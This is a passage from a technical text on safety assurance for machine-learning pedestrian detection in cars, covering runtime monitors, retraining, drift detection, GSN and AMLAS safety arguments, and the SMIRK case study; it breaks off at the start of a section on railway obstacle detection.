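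### A worked example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a model errs on 100 of 10,000 inputs. Its monitor catches 90% of the errors and rejects 2% of the correct outputs.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 9,702 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 9,712 | 288 | 10,000 |

Undetected errors fall from 1% to 0.1% of inputs, and the system rejects 2.88% of inputs. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) names these effects. In the simplified form that Dario and colleagues use, the safety gain is 0.9% (errors caught), the residual hazard is 0.1% (errors accepted) and the availability cost is 1.98% (correct outputs rejected).

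Of the 288 rejections, 198 (69%) are false alarms. This share grows as the model improves. If a better model makes only 10 errors and the monitor performs as before, the monitor catches 9 of them and raises about 200 false alarms. A driver who gets 22 false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore the alarms.

### The price of a stricter threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more errors, but some correct outputs also have high scores. The cost depends on how far the two sets of scores overlap. If both follow normal distributions of equal width, the example's figures imply that their averages are 3.3 standard deviations apart. Other thresholds would then give these results:

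| Errors caught | Undetected errors | Inputs rejected | Extra rejections per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 54 (0.5%) | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 288 (2.9%) | 6 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,648 (16%) | 151 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 4,092 (41%) | about 2,700 |

A monitor can catch errors with extreme scores while raising few false alarms. The remaining errors have scores typical of correct outputs, so catching them means flagging many correct outputs too. Bensalem and colleagues describe the limiting case, a monitor that warns on every input, which makes the network safe but of no practical use.

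### When rejection is itself hazardous

The table treats a rejected input as harmless, which depends on the fallback. Let $h_e$ be the average harm from an undetected error and $h_r$ the average harm from a rejection. In the worked example, the monitor reduces total harm only if

$$10h_e+288h_r<100h_e,\quad\text{so}\quad h_r<0.31\,h_e.$$

That condition is easy to meet if the fallback is a warning light. But raising the share of errors caught from 90% to 99% is worthwhile only if a rejection does less than 1/151 of the harm of an undetected error, and sudden braking on a motorway might do more harm than that. Yang and Wang call such false alarms "nuisance activations" and note that they create new risks.

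If the monitor correctly flags that the network may have missed a pedestrian and switches automatic emergency braking off, the car still does not brake, and the pedestrian benefits only if the driver notices her in time. This would still count as a safety gain under the metric. Slowing down would help more, because a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 7 metres from 30 km/h.

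Fallbacks can also work least well in the conditions that trigger them. A low sun that blinds the camera may blind the driver who has to take over. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, and stopping may be dangerous if the car is on a level crossing. A second sensor channel avoids these problems if it can keep the function running, but it needs its own safety evidence.

### Out-of-distribution detectors in 2022

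*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, an early comparison, showed how erratic detectors of unfamiliar inputs could be. It tested three detectors on four network designs trained to classify small photographs into ten classes. The simplest detector used the network's highest class probability. The other two, ODIN and OpenMax, adjusted the image or the output to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. The unfamiliar inputs were other photographs, house numbers and random noise.

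The study scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. The best score for images of house numbers was 97%. For random noise, scores ranged from almost 100% with one network to 6% with another, whose detector nearly always rated noise as more normal than real photographs.

A good AUROC did not guarantee a usable threshold. When the detectors rejected 95% of the unfamiliar photographs, they also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones, partly because the two collections had some classes in common.

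The most worrying result is that small changes to a network can greatly affect how well a detector works with it. The researchers saved each network every ten passes through the training data and tested the detectors on all the saved versions. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 10 points for photographs and 20 for house numbers. The researchers could not tell from the training results which version would work well with a detector.

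### FAME and rules about behaviour

Yang and Wang's 2025 Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME) checks a model's outputs without needing access to the inside of the network. Engineers write rules about the outputs they expect in a formal language called signal temporal logic, and a program turns these rules into a monitor. In the test, any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres had to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

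The test used a YOLOv4 pedestrian detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 100 runs under ordinary conditions, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network.

In one run, the car turned a corner into low sun, and the network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the software had been tracking that pedestrian. This check would not work for a pedestrian the network had never detected.

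With only 31 failures, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 79% to 99%. The test also favours the monitor, because Yang and Wang defined failure by the same rule that the monitor checks. In the two failures it missed, the network had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check this because it contains the true identity of every object, but a car on the road lacks that information.

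The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. Yang and Wang calculate that false alarms could still occur in up to 3.6% of runs. If a run lasted one minute, that rate would mean one false alarm every 28 minutes of driving, whereas the earlier SOTIF example permitted one false braking in 5,000 hours. They do not report false alarms for the difficult runs, where an over-sensitive monitor would be most likely to raise them.

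### Measurements from 2026

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The out-of-distribution monitor checked four properties of the image, such as brightness, against their range in the training data. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections.

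The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other, since the number of errors they caught together was nearly the sum of what each caught alone. The last column is less encouraging, because a monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would also catch about 20% of the errors, and the first two monitors did little better than that. With all three in place, the system rejected 41% of images, and its results on the images it accepted were only slightly more reliable than before.

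The out-of-distribution monitor did much better on the out-of-distribution images it was built to detect. In the thickest artificial fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the monitor caught 96% of these errors. But it rejected 95% of all images, including most of those the network got right. Dario and colleagues judge this availability too low for safety-critical use.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed a person in an image, which is the failure that matters for the braking camera. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement as a warning. On everyday photographs, its AUROC for identifying images with missed people was 93%. Three standard out-of-distribution detectors scored between 52% and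 54%, barely better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, because it learned from labelled failures and the others did not. The results still show that the detector can miss a person in an image that looks familiar.

With a threshold set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the share of people detected in accepted images rose from 64% to 85%. In images of rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66% to 71%. It reached an average of 34% across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and cartoons. The paper's closing claim of 85% on both familiar and new kinds of image does not match these results. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay from running a second large network.

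A monitor can also watch the whole driving system for signs of an impending collision. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, report median warning times of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds in simulation. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 2.8 seconds to stop at 5 m/s², so many of the warnings would come early enough. They also report that detection improved by up to 37.8 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame. At 20 frames a second, that rate would average one false alarm a second unless other software filtered the alarms.

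### Can a monitor claim diagnostic coverage?

Yang and Wang argue that a FAME monitor provides the "diagnostic coverage" that ISO 26262 requires of safety mechanisms. The standard defines this term for hardware, as the percentage of an element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. Its thresholds for low, medium and high coverage are 60%, 90% and 99%, so 93.5% would count as medium.

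For hardware, engineers can base this percentage on the physical ways in which a part fails. Error-correcting memory detects a flipped bit whatever image the camera has just taken. For a trained model, the nearest equivalent is the share of its errors that the monitor catches in use:

$$\mathrm{DC}=\frac{\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{N(x)\neq f(x)\}\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x)>\tau\}\,O_p(x)}{\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{N(x)\neq f(x)\}\,O_p(x)}.$$

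This coverage depends on the operational profile because its denominator is the model's probability of failure on demand. Suppose the earlier network, with a failure probability of 0.07%, has a monitor that recognises glare well but hidden people poorly.

| Pedestrian | Misses, as a share of demands | Share of misses caught | Left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 0.01% | 80% | 0.002% |
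| Against a low sun | 0.01% | 95% | 0.0005% |
| Carrying a large object | 0.05% | 10% | 0.045% |
| All | 0.07% | 32% | 0.0475% |

A test containing only the first two kinds of miss, in equal numbers, would give a coverage of 87.5%. The true coverage is 32% because the monitor fails on the same inputs as the network.

A learned monitor can miss the same hazards as the model it checks. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the model. Sharing a camera can help, since a monitor can recognise glare in an image only if it receives that image. But if nobody collected images of people behind plywood, neither the model nor the monitor will have been trained on them. A radar has its own limits, but it can still detect that something is in the road when a person is behind plywood.

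Yang and Wang also suggest ASIL decomposition, which splits a strict requirement between two independent elements. They pair a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor developed to ASIL B. Under the standard's rules, the network would then also have to meet ASIL B, whose software requirements do not fit it. Engineers could instead develop the monitor and its fallback to ASIL D and leave the network with no ASIL requirement, but the monitor would then have to achieve the safety goal by itself. Both options require the two elements to be independent, which is hard to show when the monitor's only input is the network's output.

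The claim is sound for hardware faults, such as a corrupted weight that makes the outputs erratic. For functional insufficiencies, a single percentage hides the result for the most important condition. A team could instead report the share of errors caught under each known triggering condition, and the number of errors each share is based on.

### Why repair can break what worked

Maintenance normally returns an item to a known condition. A new relay, for example, behaves as the old one did before it failed. A retrained network, however, may lose abilities it had before retraining. Machine-learning researchers call the extreme form of this "catastrophic forgetting".

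Suppose the old network gets 100 of 10,000 test inputs wrong. The team adds images of people carrying large objects and retrains. The new network corrects 50 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones.

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old network wrong | 50 | 50 |

Suppose retraining lowers a pedestrian detector's error rate from 1% to 0.8% but introduces 30 new errors. A team that looked only at the average would release the update. Regression testing means checking the new errors one by one. The update is probably an improvement if they involve distant pedestrians on the pavement, but the team should not release it if they include adults in plain view a few metres ahead.

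A regression test that finds no new errors is still limited by its size. To show with 95% confidence that an update breaks fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the cases that used to work, the team needs to test about 30,000 independent cases that used to work and find no new errors.

Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that a training step could even make the controller safer but the vehicle less safe. Suppose the old network makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 90, while the retrained network makes 40 and the monitor catches 20. The network makes 60% fewer errors, but the number that go undetected doubles from 10 to 20. This can happen if training removes the obvious errors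 first and leaves those that the monitor cannot recognise.

### From field data to a new release

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 extends the field monitoring that ISO 21448 requires. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the clause's headings cover planning for operation, field data collection, field risk evaluation, countermeasures, and "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". They also include periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, since conditions on the road can change even if the software does not.

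For the braking camera, the manufacturer could start collecting field data from the inputs that the monitor rejects. Yang and Wang store the input, the model's output and the broken rule whenever FAME raises an alarm, and use these records for retraining. Such records leave out errors that the monitor missed, so the manufacturer could also label a random sample of accepted inputs. At the worked example's error rate of about 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three errors.

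Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, such as the arrival of electric scooters in a city. A common way to detect it is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let $r_t$ be the percentage of inputs that the monitor rejects on day $t$. The manufacturer calculates

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+r_t-k)$$

and investigates when $C_t$ exceeds a limit. With a normal rejection rate of 2.88% and $k=3.5$, the sum stays near zero. If the rate rises to 5%, the sum grows by 1.5 a day and passes a limit of 5 on the fourth day. One bad day would not trigger the alarm, but a lasting change would. The method cannot detect drift that leaves the rejection rate unchanged, for instance if more people start to carry objects that neither the network nor the monitor recognises.

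In medicine, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applied a CUSUM procedure to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The procedure raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was locked, whereas a continually retrained model adapted and stayed well calibrated. Car makers cannot easily copy continual retraining, because each retrained model needs approval before it goes into cars.

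After an alarm, the team has to estimate the risk and choose a countermeasure. Retraining is slow, so the first response may be to restrict the function. If the manufacturer disables the braking function in a condition that makes up 5% of driving, and needs 90 days to collect images, label them, retrain, test and get approval, the function is unavailable for 1.2% of that year's driving time. Maintainability therefore directly affects availability, and most of the downtime is spent preparing data and evidence rather than installing the software.

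Re-validation repeats the tests of the model, the AI system and the vehicle function, and re-approval is a decision on whether to accept the updated safety argument. For redeployment, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* recommends protecting updates against accidental or deliberate corruption. It also describes keeping the live model running while a backup is updated. A manufacturer could use the same arrangement to run the new network alongside the old one and compare their outputs before giving the new one control of the brakes.

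### Which earlier evidence survives an update

Retraining automatically invalidates evidence about a particular set of weights, but not evidence about the vehicle, the road or the data. For an update that changes the weights but not the function, the ODD or the hardware, the evidence divides roughly as follows.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and acceptance criteria | Survive, unless field data contradict an assumption |
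| Tests of the camera driver and inference code | Survive if the code is identical, but the team must check the newly converted network |
| Memory protection and hardware failure rates | Survive |
| Estimate of the operational profile | Survives until the inputs drift |
| Labelled test images | Survive as inputs, but every result on them expires |
| Failure-free demands or kilometres | Expire, unless the team can justify a comparison with the new network |
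| ODD monitor | Survives, because it does not depend on the network |
| Out-of-distribution monitor based on the images alone | Needs new limits if the training data have changed |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | Needs new thresholds, and a rebuild if it uses the network's internal values |
| Share of errors that any monitor catches | Expires, because the errors are different |

Test images remain valid only while they stay independent of training. If developers study the failures on a test set and collect similar training images to correct them, the next result on that set will be too favourable. After several updates, the set measures how well the team has fixed known problems, and the team needs new test images that it has not used to guide training.

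A team can replay recordings of past drives through the new network and compare each detection with the old one. But if the new network would have made the car brake half a second earlier, every later frame shows a scene that would not have occurred. Claims about the car's behaviour therefore need simulation or new driving, although replay can support claims about detections.

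## Building the safety argument

By the time a team wants to release the braking function, it has hazard analyses, data checks, test results and monitor measurements, each covering part of the risk. A safety argument sets out how they combine to support the claim that the function is safe enough.

An assessor can check compliance with much of ISO 26262 using the standard's tables of methods. An assessor cannot check a trained model this way, because nobody knows a list of tests and training methods that would make any network safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* observes that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements for the safety case and leave each company to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The assessor therefore has to judge the company's reasoning as well as its results.

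### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines the notation and gives guidance to people who write, read and approve arguments.

Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for a drawing tool, describes the main elements of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution refers to evidence. Context gives the information needed to interpret a claim. A justification gives the reason for a choice, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises writing each goal as a single statement that is either true or false, so "pedestrian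 testing" would not qualify as a goal.

A short argument for the braking camera might read:

- Goal 1: While switched on, the braking function misses no more than 1 in 6,000 pedestrians who step into the car's path.
  - Context: City streets at up to 60 km/h, by day or under street lighting, without heavy snow.
  - Strategy: Treat low sun separately from all other conditions.
  - Justification: The safety analysis found no other condition in which the network did much worse.
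  - Goal 2: The function switches off whenever the sun is low in front of the camera.
    - Solution: Test report for the software that calculates the sun's position.
  - Goal 3: In all other conditions, the function misses no more than 1 in 6,000 pedestrians.
    - Solution: Report of 18,000 independent test demands without a miss.
    - Assumption: The pedestrians in the test resemble those on the road.

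If Goals 2 and 3 are true, so is Goal 1. But suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 carries something large and the network misses half of them. The network would then miss at least 1 in 2,000 pedestrians, three times the limit. A test that resembled the road would have included about 18 such people and almost certainly produced a miss. Both reports could be accurate and Goal 1 still be false, because the assumption is wrong.

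### The six stages of AMLAS

In the University of York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a team builds this argument tree while developing the model, rather than afterwards to defend decisions it has already made. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the method into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a reusable argument pattern with its own evidence.

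| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements, description of the system and its surroundings | Safety requirements for the learned component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a review of them | The model's requirements correctly express those of the component |
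| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements, three data sets and a record of how the team made them | The data are sufficient for developing and checking the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a log of design choices and internal test results | The team developed the model appropriately, and it passes the internal tests |
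| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and separate verification data | Independent test results | The model meets its requirements on data that did not influence its training |
| 6. Deployment | The model, system requirements and operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The requirements hold in the complete system and continue to hold in use |

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, the team returns to stage 3 if the network fails verification because of poor data, and to stage 2 if no network could meet the requirement.

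AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so it cannot show that 1 in 6,000 was the wrong limit. York's SACE guidance works at a higher level than AMLAS and covers the whole system in its environment, in eight stages (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*).

### SMIRK's design

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Swedish companies and researchers built it to publish a complete safety case for a machine-learning component, including the code, the data and all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes. They applied the SOTIF process to the whole system and AMLAS to the component.

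The ODD is deliberately very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary software calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds (78 metres from a stationary object at 70 km/h), the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, an object-detection network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the network detects a pedestrian and the detection passes a monitor's check, the car brakes at full power.

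The monitor contains an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs the image. It was trained on images of pedestrians, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object. Simple rules also reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. Once the monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later frames.

This monitor can prevent false braking but cannot catch a missed pedestrian. The choice follows from the hazard analysis, in which the team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than false braking. The team judged, however, that the driver could still brake for a pedestrian but could do almost nothing about false braking.

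The simulator supplied eight human figures, each in 616 scripted scenarios, and five plain shapes such as cones and cubes. The team trained the network on three of the figures. The final verification used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training or internal testing. Engineers who had not helped develop the network carried out this verification on 208,884 images.

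### SMIRK's results

The main verification results were as follows.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

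SMIRK's team concluded that the component met every requirement, but it does not meet the last one as written. The specification allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, whereas the results tables allow 3%. One limit is presumably a mistake. If the specification is right, the network meets the requirement on its own but not when combined with its monitor.

The monitor was necessary to meet the limit on false positives. It reduced false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or nine extra misses for each false positive removed. About half of the original false positives were harmless, because they were children whom the network had found but outlined poorly, and braking for them would have been correct.

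The published results also show that the monitor raised misses of the businesswoman from 74 to 87 and misses of men from 54 to 2,600. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker, so his clothing may have looked unfamiliar to the autoencoder. Since the three figures appear in the same scenarios, about a third of the close-range images should show him. His miss rate within 50 metres would then be over 8%, above the 7% limit that the three figures meet on average. The paper discusses the results for children in detail but does not mention the result for men.

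The complete system did better in simulated driving. The team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that covered every pair of conditions. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker. It also braked in 25 variants with slightly altered values, and never braked for a plain shape. By the failure-free calculation, even 50 independent, representative runs would only support the claim that the chance of not braking is below about 6%.

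The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s. Hard braking should have slowed it by several metres per second in the roughly one second before impact, so the simulated brakes probably responded late. Both tests counted as passes because the car was only required to start braking.

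### What the SMIRK team learned

The team found SOTIF and AMLAS compatible. SOTIF kept the team focused on the sensors, software and brakes as a whole, while AMLAS specified the evidence needed for the machine-learning component. Building a prototype first also made the later safety work faster.

The simulated scenes contained few objects other than pedestrians, so the network did not learn to tell people from plain shapes until the team added cylinders to its training images.

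Newcomers found the test metrics confusing. For example, a detection that overlaps a real pedestrian too little counts as a false positive for the network, even though the car should brake. The team therefore used the term "ghost braking" for false braking by the car, and recommends teaching everyone on a project what the metrics mean.

The autoencoder also took several attempts. It could recognise large changes such as nightfall when given the whole image, but not a cone, which took up too little of the picture. It worked better when given only the detected object, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. It remained unreliable at distances under 10 metres, so the team switched it off in that range.

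### SMIRK on a public road

SMIRK's developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the data and deployment work to change the most. Several claims in the safety case hold only because the simulator is also SMIRK's operating environment.

| Claim | Support in the simulator | Problem on a public road |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the pedestrians in the ODD | The simulator's catalogue has eight figures | No catalogue lists every pedestrian |
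| The labels are correct | The simulator knows which pixels belong to a person | People have to label the images and make mistakes |
| The component rejects other objects | It rejected plain shapes | Animals, bins and posters look more like people than a cube does |
| The radar detects pedestrians | Every person has the same radar signature | Signatures vary with size, posture and carried objects |
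| The test platform represents the operating platform | They are the same simulator | The car has a different camera, computer and brakes |

The requirements are also harder to apply to other systems than the team suggests. The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that SMIRK worked with it but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of injury, which would be necessary for a real car.

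SMIRK's evidence doesn't cover the woman with the plywood. In its tests, "occluded" means that a pedestrian's outline touches the edge of the image, so none of the pedestrians is behind an object. If the network did detect her, the monitor might reject her as unfamiliar, and the driver would have to brake.

### From causes to evidence

AMLAS organises evidence by stage of development, whereas *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) organises it by how a failure comes about. Burton's causal chain, which resembles the one in ISO/PAS 8800, runs from a cause, such as a gap in the training data, to a wrong output. The wrong output becomes a failure only if the rest of the machine-learning system does not compensate for it.

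Burton begins with a safety contract. For every input $i$ that meets the assumptions $A$, the output of the system $M$ should meet the guarantees $G$. Nobody can prove this for all inputs, so he accepts the system if the guarantees hold with at least a chosen probability $AC$:

$$P\big(G(i,M(i))\mid A(i)\big)\ge AC.$$

He distinguishes four categories of evidence:

- direct measurements of the system's failure rate
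- tests of particular weaknesses in the model, such as long runs of misses
- the share of errors that measures during operation catch
- measures during development, such as better training data

The argument then takes the form

$$(E_1\ge VT_1)\wedge\dots\wedge(E_n\ge VT_n)\;\Rightarrow_{\mathrm{ind}}\;1-\lambda\ge AC,$$

where $E_k$ is a result, $VT_k$ is its target and $\lambda$ is the system's measured failure rate. The arrow marks an inductive step, which Burton calls a "leap of faith", because all the results could meet their targets while the conclusion is false. Evidence about causes is meant to make that leap smaller. If a team knows that most misses come from glare, for example, it can test for glare directly and measure how many of those misses the radar catches.

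His worked example for pedestrian detection includes these chains.

| Error | Cause | Measure during development | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The network is sensitive to tiny changes in the image | Train on images altered to mislead it | Calculate how much change the result can withstand |
| Missed pedestrian | The training data were underspecified | Balance the training set | Compare with other sensors |
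| False detection | Conditions have shifted since training | None | Detect out-of-distribution inputs |

SMIRK's autoencoder belongs in the last row of the table. It addresses false detections, so the safety argument needs other evidence about missed pedestrians. Burton notes that some misses may have no effective countermeasure during operation, which makes training and testing more important.

The plywood example belongs in the middle row, where Burton measures how balanced a training set is by how well it covers a model of the ODD. Full coverage would not show how well the set represents a feature missing from that model, such as carried objects, and the same was true of the stop-sign images. His method organises the known causes but has no special means of finding unknown ones, and it leaves the numerical targets to each application.

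### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a more demanding form of safety argument. It adds defeaters, which are reasons a claim or a step in the argument could be wrong. Developers must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe the five kinds of step that it allows. For the braking function, these could be:

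| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a claim more concrete | Replace "safe enough" with a limit on missed pedestrians |
| Substitute an equivalent or more useful claim | Replace "the function is safe" with "the function meets its requirements" |
| Divide a claim into parts | Treat low sun and other conditions separately |
| Calculate | Derive the permitted rate of misses from the accepted rate of injury |
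| Bring in evidence | Use a test report to support a claim about the network |

A side claim states what must be true for a step in the argument to be valid. For instance, "the function meets its requirements" can replace "the function is safe" only if the requirements are complete and correct. For a trained model, that side claim is probably harder to support than the claim that the model passed its tests.

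Chen and colleagues add a template for finding all the claims that a self-driving vehicle's safety argument needs. They divide the vehicle's life into requirements, testing and operation, and split these into fifteen activities, such as test planning and incident handling. For each activity they consider six factors, giving 90 combinations: people, tools, methods, materials (including data), organisational environment and measurement. For test execution, a team would ask who ran the tests, which simulator and images they used, and how they checked the results.

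The template should reveal missing work, such as a test set that nobody reviewed. But it covers only the development process, so a team could fill in all 90 combinations and still overlook a road hazard such as plywood.

Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for focusing on development, giving limited coverage to systems that learn or adapt in use, and relying on manual work. They want software to generate the argument diagrams from spreadsheets. This would help a team update its argument after retraining, but somebody would still have to judge whether the old evidence applied to the retrained network.

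### Safety cases for AI systems in general

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers AI more broadly, with a focus on generative models and agents. It gives three reasons why traditional safety cases fit such systems poorly: developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, there may be no correct answers to test against, and an outside supplier may make changes to the model that the system owner can't control.

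These reasons apply only partly to the braking camera. Its network has one task, people can label most test images, and the manufacturer decides when to change the network. Having to discover the network's behavior after training is still a problem, because nobody wrote down how it should treat plywood.

Lee and colleagues classify claims, arguments and evidence so that teams can reuse them. A claim may assert a property, set a constraint or describe what a system can or cannot do. Their five types of argument include comparison, as when a manufacturer claims that its function is no worse than a careful driver. They warn that a comparison can be weak if nobody has assessed the baseline. SMIRK has a similar weakness, since its safety case relies on the driver to brake for missed pedestrians but does not measure how often drivers do so. Lee and colleagues' case study concerns software that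 evaluates government tenders, so it does not test the approach on vehicles.

### Arguments that persuade wrongly

GSN shows the structure of an argument, but a well-structured argument can still reach a false conclusion. Chen and colleagues note that the notation gives little guidance on judging whether evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes use it to document decisions they have already made. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a related concern in his official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft. A safety case that starts from the claim that a system is safe can encourage its writers to look for supporting evidence and overlook doubts.

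One reply is to argue separately about how much confidence the evidence deserves. In the short argument for the braking camera, suppose the team is 95% confident in the sun detector, 95% confident in the statistical result of the pedestrian test, and 80% confident that the test resembled the road. The chances of being wrong add up to 30%, so the team can be at least 70% confident in the top claim. It can raise this figure most by checking whether the test resembled the road. But the 80% is a judgement, and an optimistic team could choose a higher number.

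Another reply is to search for defeaters. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists confidence arguments and "dialectic" notation, which records challenges, among the changes to GSN. The German research institute fortiss developed a formal model of the notation in which a defeater can challenge any element, including an assumption or a piece of evidence.

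A reviewer of the braking argument might write, "Nobody in the 18,000 test demands carried a large object." The team could refute this by finding such people in the recordings, or it could test the network on them, or accept the risk and say so. This challenge requires the reviewer to think of carried objects first. For a more general challenge that does not depend on thinking of a specific gap, the team could draw a random sample of pedestrians from fleet recordings and look for any kind that the test lacks. Chen and colleagues still count handling defeaters in practice and confirmation bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

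Independent assessors have less reason to want the claim to be true. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each safety case for consistency and authentic evidence. They also propose a registry of the approved versions so that others can compare them.

SMIRK shows that independent checking alone may not be enough. Reviewers from several organisations formally inspected its requirements, and separate engineers verified the network. The engineers concluded that it met every requirement, but the results tables used a looser limit than the specification. They also divided the results by sex and age but did not report that nearly all the monitor's extra misses involved one pedestrian figure. An assessor could find both problems by comparing the specification with the results and recalculating the miss rate for each pedestrian figure.

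Outsiders can check SMIRK because its developers published the evidence, but they may find it harder to check a commercial system. SMIRK's industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, even for a brake that works only in a simulator, and the project removed most of the record of which partner contributed what.

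## Railway, industrial and aviation practice

The railway sector has no SOTIF standard and no counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800. A team developing a learned component for a train has to apply EN 50126, the railway RAMS standard, which covers systems regardless of the technology they use.

### Obstacle detection in the EN 50126 lifecycle

On most lines, a driver watches the track. From grade of automation 3 (GoA 3) upwards, the train has no driver, so on-board equipment has to watch the track instead. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists three typical safety goals for this equipment. It should recognise dangerous objects in the space the train needs to pass, recognise people in that space or close enough for the train's suction to endanger them, and avoid emergency braking without cause.

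IEC's *Railway applications*, the international edition of EN 50126, replaced the 2002 edition in July 2025. Its twelve life-cycle phases would cover an obstacle detector.

| Phase | For the obstacle detector |
|---|---|
| 1–2. Concept, system definition and operational context | The line, its speeds, weather and level crossings, and what drivers do there now |
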